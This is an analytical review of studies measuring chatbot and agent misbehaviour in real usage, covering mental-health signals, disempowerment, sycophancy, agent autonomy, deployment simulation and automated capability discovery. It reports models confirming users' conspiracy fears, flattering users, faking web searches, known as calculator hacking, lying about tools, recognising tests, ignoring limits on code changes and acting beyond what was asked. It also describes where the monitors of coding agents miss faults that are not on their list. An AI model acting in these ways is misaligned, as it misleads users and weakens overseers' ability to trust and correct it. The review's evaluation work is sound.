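For psychosis or mania, the calculation is 0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000. Adding the three rows would count some people twice, because one user can show several signs. The message figure for suicide covers a wider range of signs than the user figure, including implicit ones. The weekly numbers don't determine the yearly total. For psychosis or mania, it could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people appeared every week, to about 29 million, if every week brought entirely new people.

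The larger uncertainty is whether the detector is right. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Let p be the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Then:

flagged share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If the detector catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users, about 400,000 of the 560,000 flagged people are false alarms. The other 160,000 are half of the real cases, so the true number is about 320,000. If the detector still catches half but makes no false alarms, the true number is 1.12 million. Both totals are consistent with the published 0.07%, so these estimates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

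OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had made responses that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less common across these areas. Clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The company still had enough evidence to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. It already tested for suicide and self-harm, so it had foreseen that risk. All three are second-grade harms, outside the tracked categories of its framework.

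### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic and two elsewhere, came closest to studying what Anthropic had left out in June. They used Clio to look for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to judge or act in ways that go against their own values.

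The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. For example, suppose a user fears they have a rare disease because of a few common symptoms. Explaining that many conditions cause those symptoms and suggesting a doctor would rate "none", while confirming the user's diagnosis without caveats would rate "severe".

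About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Anthropic gives the corresponding rates as 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. With only four levels, this is a lenient test, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The rates are therefore more useful for comparing subjects than for giving exact counts.

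In some clusters, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude confirmed their suspicions with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, and the users built larger conspiracy theories on each confirmation. In other clusters, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions on when to send them, and users came back for the next one.

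In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers also found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report what happened next. The true rates could also be lower if the model misread some transcripts.

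User ratings are a poor way to detect this harm. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. A user who trusts Claude's account of a conspiracy has no reason to rate it poorly. Training models to earn high ratings could therefore reward disempowering behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 invented prompts with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Choosing the highest-scoring answers neither reduced disempowering responses nor increased them much.

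In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. However, the mix of conversations that get rated may have changed more than the model did. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 ratings concern disempowering conversations and 500 are complaints about failed tasks, a better model that eliminates the complaints would double the disempowering share from 1% to 2% without any change in the disempowering conversations.

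The main findings are second grade, since Sharma and colleagues themselves cite earlier reports linking long chatbot conversations to delusions. The researchers were looking for users who treated the AI as an authority, but their classifier unexpectedly also flagged conversations in which users made Claude call them "Master" and play the servant. They attributed this to an imperfect classifier, but noted that such role-play might inflate some users' sense of power. This pattern may be the best candidate here for the first grade, though nobody has shown that it was previously undescribed.

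### Whether the model caused the harm

A rate of 0.07% can tell a crisis service how many people may need help, but not whether the chatbot harmed any of them. To know that, we would need a comparison:

effect of the chatbot = chance of harm with it − chance of harm for the same people without it

Usage data gives at best an estimate of the first number. People in a crisis may turn to ChatGPT because it is available at three in the morning. ChatGPT may make some of them worse and help others, and the rate of crises among its users could be the same in all these cases.

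Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for a randomised trial, of whom 981 completed 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice of topic. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and socialised less than the others.

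Even this trial can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonely. Everyone used it, so there was no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants also chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The trial gives better evidence on how text and voice compare, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Voice users had better results for loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, but only after the researchers adjusted for time spent. The assigned mode may have affected that time, so adjusting for it loses some of the benefit of randomising.

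Clinical cases have a similar problem. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the cases that doctors linked to AI involved a first episode of psychosis. People may be especially vulnerable when an illness begins, but to tell, we would need to know what share of the centre's other psychosis patients were also having a first episode. Some patients may also have become ill before their conversations with AI began.

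Studies of chat logs can at least show what the model did. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, described an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of delusional users. Because the researchers studied people who already had delusions, the logs cannot show how often chatbots cause them. But reinforcing a delusion is bad behaviour even if the delusion would have developed anyway, and a developer can train a model not to do it.

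For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, meaning that it agreed too readily or praised too much. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not.

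Anthropic chose to work on relationships, which had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. It identified how users pressured Claude and wrote artificial training conversations that reproduced that pressure. In a test built from difficult real conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, though other changes between the models may have contributed. Sycophancy was already well known outside the framework, so this finding is again of the second grade, but Anthropic learned from the usage data where sycophancy was concentrated and what triggered it.

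### What agents do

Chat studies provide little evidence about agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, by agents that its customers had built on Claude. Claude rated each action from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the ratings within clusters.

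Most actions were low-risk, and nearly half were in software engineering. A human appeared to be involved in 73%, though this is an upper estimate because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions (about 8,000 in the sample) seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

In the riskiest cluster Anthropic lists, agents hid code meant to steal access keys inside what looked like normal software development. The cluster had an average risk score of 6.0 and an average autonomy score of 8.0. Other clusters involved moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory and retrieving patients' medical records. Anthropic believes many of the apparent thefts were security tests, and it could not tell whether agents trading cryptocurrency were using real money.

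This uncertainty makes the findings hard to grade. If a customer ordered a real theft of access keys, it would be second grade at Anthropic, whose framework has no threshold for cyberattacks. If an agent stole the keys on its own initiative, the theft might count as third-grade sabotage. If the theft was a test, nobody was harmed.

Anthropic had a fuller view of Claude Code, its programming agent, because it could follow whole sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions' experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention.

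Anthropic could not follow its customers' agents in this way because it could not reliably link their separate requests into sessions. An agent might read a file of passwords in one action and upload a file to a website in another. Either action could be routine, so an analyst who saw them separately might never notice that the agent was stealing passwords.

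## Finding new misbehaviour by replaying past conversations

Most studies of real usage start with a specific question, such as how often users become dependent on a chatbot, and then count the relevant conversations. OpenAI has published two more open-ended methods for finding what a model does wrong. In one, a model reads how users react to ChatGPT's answers. In the other, staff replay old conversations using a new model to find its faults before releasing it.

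### Reading users' reactions

Users disappointed by ChatGPT tend to complain outright or sound more discouraged as the conversation goes on. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used these reactions to find faults that nobody had listed. She had reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, search past conversations for places where the user's mood got worse. The models then checked whether something ChatGPT did wrong could explain the change, quoted their evidence, and grouped the diagnoses into themes.

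In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether it should remove single cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking or making a backup, and the user later said that all their data was gone. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code could easily have missed the problem. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times while the user waited for hours.

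Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Mood can therefore help find violations, but checking only these conversations could miss most of them. For example, if moods worsened in a tenth of conversations and violations were twice as common there as elsewhere, those conversations would contain only 2/(2 + 9), or 18%, of all violations. Like the user ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, mood also fails to reveal a problem when the user is happy with a delusion.

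The themes matched what people already knew about OpenAI's models, for example that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. This is a good sign that the method detects real differences, but it isn't evidence that the method finds unknown ones. Most of the published examples are also new cases of behaviour that OpenAI's written rules already prohibited.

Stronger models did this work better. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 judged severity more accurately than the older o3, which was more accurate than o1. The models ranked in the same order on a score that rewards finding real problems and penalises false alarms. However, Sheahan deliberately included a higher proportion of problems in the test set than real traffic contains, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in real use.

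### Deployment simulation

A method that depends on users' reactions can only find a fault after it has affected somebody. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a way to look earlier. It has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
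2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to the list, fix the instructions that an AI grader will use for each category, and count how often each one occurs. This rate is their forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

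Let r(X→Y) be the rate of some misbehaviour when model X answers openings from conversations with model Y, and let r(X) be its rate once people are using X. The method assumes that:

r(X→Y) ≈ r(X)

Replaying past conversations can fail if people use the new model differently, because the old openings then no longer represent what they ask. It can also fail if the simulated environment differs from the real one, for instance if web searches return different results.

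The replay also stops after the new model's first reply. The researchers simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But in a long conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the replay would not show whether the new model would have discouraged a user's delusion from the start or encouraged it sooner.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. These were the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers who build products on the models. Eleven of their 20 categories covered harmful content,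 such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, along with signs that the model thought it was in a test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories. In 13 cases across three releases, the real rate of a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual test did so in 7.

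Part of this gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. Every model had a perfect score for extremism on the usual test, so the test wrongly predicted no change in all three. In the other 10 cases, the simulation was right nine times and the usual test seven times. Only four of the original 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The researchers made the other nine predictions after the models were already in use.

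Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by proportion. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because some misbehaviours are much more common than others in every model. In the figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

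Williams and colleagues tested the forecasts against this simple alternative. For K cases in N replies and a forecast rate p, they scored each forecast with:

loss = −[K·log(p) + (N − K)·log(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation had a lower loss than a forecast that assumed unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave p = 0.66, so there is no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

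| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

These are selected rates per 100,000 replies. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted nearly all of the increase. Its forecast for fabricated facts was bad enough to cancel this out in the average, because the loss gives the most weight to common behaviours. Without calculator hacking, forecasts from the simulation and from the old rates would be almost equally accurate.

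The researchers point out that the simulation had a smaller error than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where rates really changed. Developers most want to know about these categories, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be. Choosing them afterwards also puts the old rates at a disadvantage, since a forecast of no change must be wrong wherever there was a large change.

The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had seen the results. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the alternatives. The corrections weakened the case for their own method, and they say its remaining advantage over the usual test (p = 0.047) should not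 count as confirmation.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might get a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. Any remaining differences from real use could then come only from the simulated environment, and they accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

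OpenAI has kept using the method. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a July report on the model's safety tests, the typical error had fallen to a factor of 1.2. This figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so it leaves out any error from changes in what people ask. OpenAI had also changed the simulation too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The fifth step therefore did not happen, and forecasts that nobody checks are not useful for accountability.

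### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator and then behaved as though it had searched the web, which could mislead users. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and describe it as a new form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developer intended. In GPT-5.1, it was more frequent than any other misaligned behaviour they measured in these releases. It was also the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

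OpenAI's announcement says in one place that deployment simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", and in another that the method "would have surfaced" it. The research paper supports the second version. It calls the result a "retrospective detection", meaning that the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 after it had happened and their audit picked out the behaviour.

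The documents from the time fit this account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published with the models on 12 November, has no section on deception and does not mention the behaviour, although someone at the company may have known about it. A month later, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported some form of deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1's traffic, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.2. It listed reward hacking as one form but did not name calculator hacking. OpenAI's post on production evaluations, an earlier account of the replay method, also dates from December 2025. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) credits that research with reporting the behaviour in GPT-5.1, and adds the behaviour to the kinds of deception that OpenAI checks for before release. On this evidence, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with the fault and showed only later that a replay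 could have revealed it.

The result is still useful because the audit found this habit without anyone having to predict it and write a test for it. Reading the old conversations could not have revealed it, because they came from GPT-5, which did not have the habit. It appeared only when GPT-5.1 wrote new replies to ordinary requests.

The later forecast for GPT-5.4 is more worrying, because the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to the simulated environment. They suspect the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves real users, a problem they say they have since fixed.

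Such an error could hide a new fault. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, a replay of 200,000 conversations would have contained three or four cases, instead of the 70 or so expected at the real rate. A fault that depends on tools is therefore easy to miss if the simulated tools differ from the real ones.

Calculator hacking fits best in the second grade, because reward hacking was already a familiar problem and nobody has shown that this version had not been described before.

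### Whether the model can tell

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for any safety test because the model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Replayed conversations should look less like tests because real people wrote the requests.

Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests. They mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or instructions to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations they misclassified came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

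This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2 raised the subject itself in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. It reasoned explicitly about being in a test of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 27% of tests designed to provoke scheming, where a model secretly works against its overseers. A broader measure, which counted any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model, gave 0.12% for real conversations, 0.08% for simulated ones and 62% for the scheming tests.

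These large differences are probably the best argument for the method. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, so the earlier replies in each transcript were in its own style. Before a release, the new model reads replies that an older model wrote. It might notice that they are not its own, and the comparison does not test for this. The chain-of-thought measures also depend on the model writing down its thinking, and the researchers warn that future models may do so less openly.

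### Replaying the work of agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the researchers want to predict.

The researchers solve this by having another model simulate the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of online services. If the new agent ran the same command as the old one, the simulator could return the original result.

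To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the inventing model had none of this extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A judge guessing at random would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time. But the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulation and the judge's instructions against each other, so a different judge might detect clues that this one missed.

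OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes using such replays to assess GPT-5.5. The model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly always at low severity. It was more likely to act as though existing work was its own, to ignore limits on what code it could change, and to start making changes when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI learned this from its own employees' sessions, which may differ from customers' work. OpenAI found no new kind of severe misalignment in the replays.

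### Public chats for outside researchers

Only a developer has its own users' conversations, so outside researchers cannot repeat these studies. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could substitute for them. WildChat's contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for agreeing to publish their chats. The researchers had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic.

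Williams and colleagues report that, for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, estimates from the old WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, and estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations by 1.75. Replaying WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in these replays at a rate similar to the real one, even though people had written the chats at least 18 months before the model existed.

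Results were much worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents: misrepresenting finished work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures probably measure error in different ways. The gap was statistically significant on a separate measure, so WildChat seems to be worse for these behaviours, but the factor of 37 is too uncertain to use as a correction.

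About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The sample contains little of the long, tool-heavy work that people now give to agents.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a grader needs to know that the model had doubts to judge whether it is hiding them.

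WildChat can also be used to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag responses it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. The researchers are unsure whether ordinary chats reveal something about severe misbehaviour or whether both rankings mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the older o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

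### How likely the audit is to notice something new

The evidence that replays can find unforeseen misbehaviour comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the simulation. Williams and colleagues call it "limited positive evidence" about the audit's sensitivity. They do not report how many false leads the audit also produced, so it is unclear how much work it would take to recognise the real discovery before a release.

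They also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They aimed to rule out any that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. This assumes the audit never misses a new behaviour that appears at least 10 times. If the audit overlooks certain kinds of behaviour, a larger sample will not help it find them.

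Replays are also limited to what people asked of older models. If a new model can do something its predecessors could not, few of the old conversations will include requests for it, and replays will miss any fault that comes with the new ability. The researchers therefore caution against relying on their results when a model's abilities or tools change sharply. OpenAI also says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

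OpenAI ran a more direct test of whether it would notice an unlisted fault, using the monitor that reviews its coding agents. The monitor is a model whose instructions list types of misbehaviour, and it rates severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI took cases that people had already labelled, removed each case's category from the list, and ran the monitor again. Of the cases rated 3 with the full list, 95% still scored at least 2, but fewer than half still scored 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would probably not have seen most of these. In April 2026, the company said it was developing further stages to bring unusual, lower-rated cases to reviewers' attention.

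## Letting one model explore what another can do

Replays can miss a new model's new abilities because they reuse old requests. One way to find those abilities is to have another model invent new requests. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) did this in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. In their method, ACD, a "scientist" model writes tasks for a "subject" model. Like Clio, ACD is meant to find "unknown unknowns", in this case abilities and failures that human test writers would not think of.

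Few safety tests attempt this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted existing benchmarks by the kind of risk they cover and found only two that dealt with entirely unforeseen behaviour.

### One task through the loop

ACD starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. In each round, the scientist receives an earlier task with its code, summaries of some others, and an instruction to write the next "interestingly new" task.

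Suppose the scientist model tests whether the subject model can follow several instructions in order. It writes a short Python program containing two versions of the task, the instructions for the subject, and a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. In an example from the paper, the subject gets the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." The subject must reverse the order of the words, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat".

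If a task has a single right answer, ordinary code can check the response. For a story or a legal argument, the function calls an AI grader based on GPT-4o, which reads the instructions and the response and decides whether the subject model succeeded.

The program tries the draft on the subject and shows the scientist the result. The scientist can then fix bugs or change the difficulty, for up to five rounds of revision. For the novelty filter, the program uses embeddings, as Clio does, to find the five most similar tasks in the archive. GPT-4o compares the new task with these five and decides whether to keep it.

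The subject gets five attempts at each task and can reason before it answers. If at least 60% of the attempts succeed, the archive records a capability; otherwise, it records a failure.

GPT-4o's answer to the example was "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The". Lu and colleagues present this as a surprising failure because the word "cat" is missing, but the task itself may be at fault. By the third step the word was "Dog", capitalized, so a case-sensitive search for "dog" would have found nothing to replace, and a computer program following the same steps could have produced exactly this answer.

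The 60% rule also matters. If the subject succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least three successes in five is:

P(pass) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.2, this is about 6%, so ACD would usually record a failure on a task that the model completes one time in five. That is reasonable for riddles, but a model that could break into a secure computer one time in five would be dangerous.

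### What the search produced

Lu and colleagues ran ACD for 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models. The weakest of these models is Llama3-8B, a small one from Meta.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

All these models date from 2024, so the results are useful for judging the method but say little about what current models can do.

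The first run cost $450, or about $0.34 for each task kept, which is much cheaper than paying an expert to write one. The researchers give a figure of about $0.10 per task, but that is the cost per round, and most rounds produced nothing that passed the filter.

By ACD's own scoring, GPT-4o passed about 89% of the tasks it had set itself. It passed all the tasks in the clusters for legal texts, recipes and dialogue, but only 55% of those in advanced mathematics. GPT-4o may really have been better at writing contracts than at solving equations, but it is also much easier to get a lenient mark for a contract.

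Someone still has to decide which of the 1,330 tasks matter. The researchers asked crowd workers which results surprised them, but the workers picked about 37%, too many to be useful. They also asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it often chose trivial successes or missed interesting failures. In the end, they chose the highlights by hand.

Even the highlights need checking. In one, GPT-4o solved a variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about five neighbours. The researchers could not find this variant online, but the version in their appendix matches the zebra puzzle, which a magazine published in 1962 and many websites have copied since. GPT-4o could therefore have learned the answer in training.

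### How well the grader catches failures

To test the tasks and the scoring, Lu and colleagues surveyed crowd workers who had used AI models before. The workers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also judged whether GPT-4o had succeeded, and Lu and colleagues compared these verdicts with the automated ones:

| | Grader: correct | Grader: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People: correct** | 72.2% | 6.4% |
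| **People: wrong** | 17.0% | 4.5% |

The researchers summarise the agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect grader:

F1 = 2 × 72.2 / (2 × 72.2 + 17.0 + 6.4) = 0.86

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that marked every answer correct would score 0.88. F1 gives no credit for recognising wrong answers, and most of the answers here were right. The grader and the crowd agreed on 77% of the tasks, but they would have agreed on about 72% if both had given verdicts at random in the same proportions.

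People marked 21.5% of the answers wrong, and the grader caught about 21% of those (4.5% of all answers). The grader marked 10.9% of all answers wrong, but people judged most of those correct (6.4% of all answers).

If these proportions held across all 1,330 tasks, only about 59 of the 143 recorded failures would be real, and about 226 other failures would have been recorded as successes. That error rate might be tolerable for a rough overview of what a model does well, but it is a serious problem for anyone using ACD to look for failures, because most of them would be listed as capabilities and overlooked.

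Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested AI graders on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The graders recognised over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones. Stronger graders reduce the problem but do not remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that one of the better models it tested still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was reversed. Majority voting among copies of the same model helped little, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

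A known error rate can be corrected for, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. Let p be the share of answers the grader passes, q₁ the share of correct answers it passes, and q₀ the share of wrong answers it catches. The true share of correct answers is then:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For ACD, q₁ is about 0.92 and q₀ about 0.21. At these rates, a model that got everything wrong would still pass 79% of the tasks, and a perfect model would pass 92%. Small errors in p therefore become large errors in θ. Llama3-8B passed only 28% of its puzzles, far below 79%, so the rates clearly vary by type of task, and a correction based on average rates would also mislead. Researchers would need to check the grader separately on puzzles, essays, code and other types of task.

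### The people could be wrong too

These calculations assume that the crowd workers judged correctly, but they may often have been wrong. They earned $0.25 per task and averaged $15.79 an hour, so they spent just under a minute on each task on average.

A minute is not enough to check the answers to many of the tasks. In one, GPT-4o had to model an imaginary cave ecosystem with differential equations. The researchers list its answer among the notable successes. However, its first equation makes the cave's glowing crystals grow or shrink exponentially unless two rates are equal. If the rates differ, four of the five equilibria that GPT-4o lists do not exist. Few people would notice this in a minute, and the researchers seem to have missed it too.

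The workers passed far fewer answers on tasks they considered difficult, while the grader's pass rate hardly changed. The grader may have passed wrong answers to hard questions because they sounded confident, or the workers may have rejected answers they could not follow. If the workers often rejected correct answers for this reason, the grader caught more than 21% of the real failures. Experts would have to mark a sample of the hard tasks, with enough time to check the answers, to determine which explanation is right.

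According to the survey, the grader was more often too lenient than too strict, but the two errors that Lu and colleagues print in full are both correct answers marked as failures. In one, GPT-4o correctly solved 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0, giving 1 and −2.5.

Three other examples in the appendix have answers that do not fit their questions. GPT-4o was asked to build a cipher from colour words but appears to have used animals, and its encoding of the message is perfect if the task called for animals. A question about the invented language Lojban has an answer about Ithkuil, and a question about an underwater species called the Resonants has an answer about the "Chromavores" of a gas planet. Each program contains two versions of its task, so a person or some code most likely mixed up the answers. In that case, GPT-4o probably did not fail the cipher task, though the example is marked as a failure. If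 the answers are printed correctly, the other two examples are obvious failures that were marked as successes.

### Puzzles instead of hazards

ACD's published examples are mostly puzzles, ciphers, stories and invented languages. None of the 25 clusters from GPT-4o's examination of itself is about weapons, hacking or deception. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist, the closest clusters were about designing cryptographic systems and the ethics of synthetic biology. The failures include mistakes in arithmetic and in rotating a small grid, neither of which is a harm.

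This is partly because of how the researchers set up the search. They asked the scientist model for surprising abilities and failures, and did not mention danger. The subject model could write only one text reply of up to 1,000 tokens, without tools. The scientist models had also been trained to avoid harmful requests, which may have made them less likely to suggest hazardous tasks.

Lu and colleagues argue that ACD could still improve safety. If it found a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer could fix the problem before release. They also cite the alien languages as evidence that ACD can test areas that ordinary benchmarks do not cover. They recommend using ACD to supplement existing safety tests.

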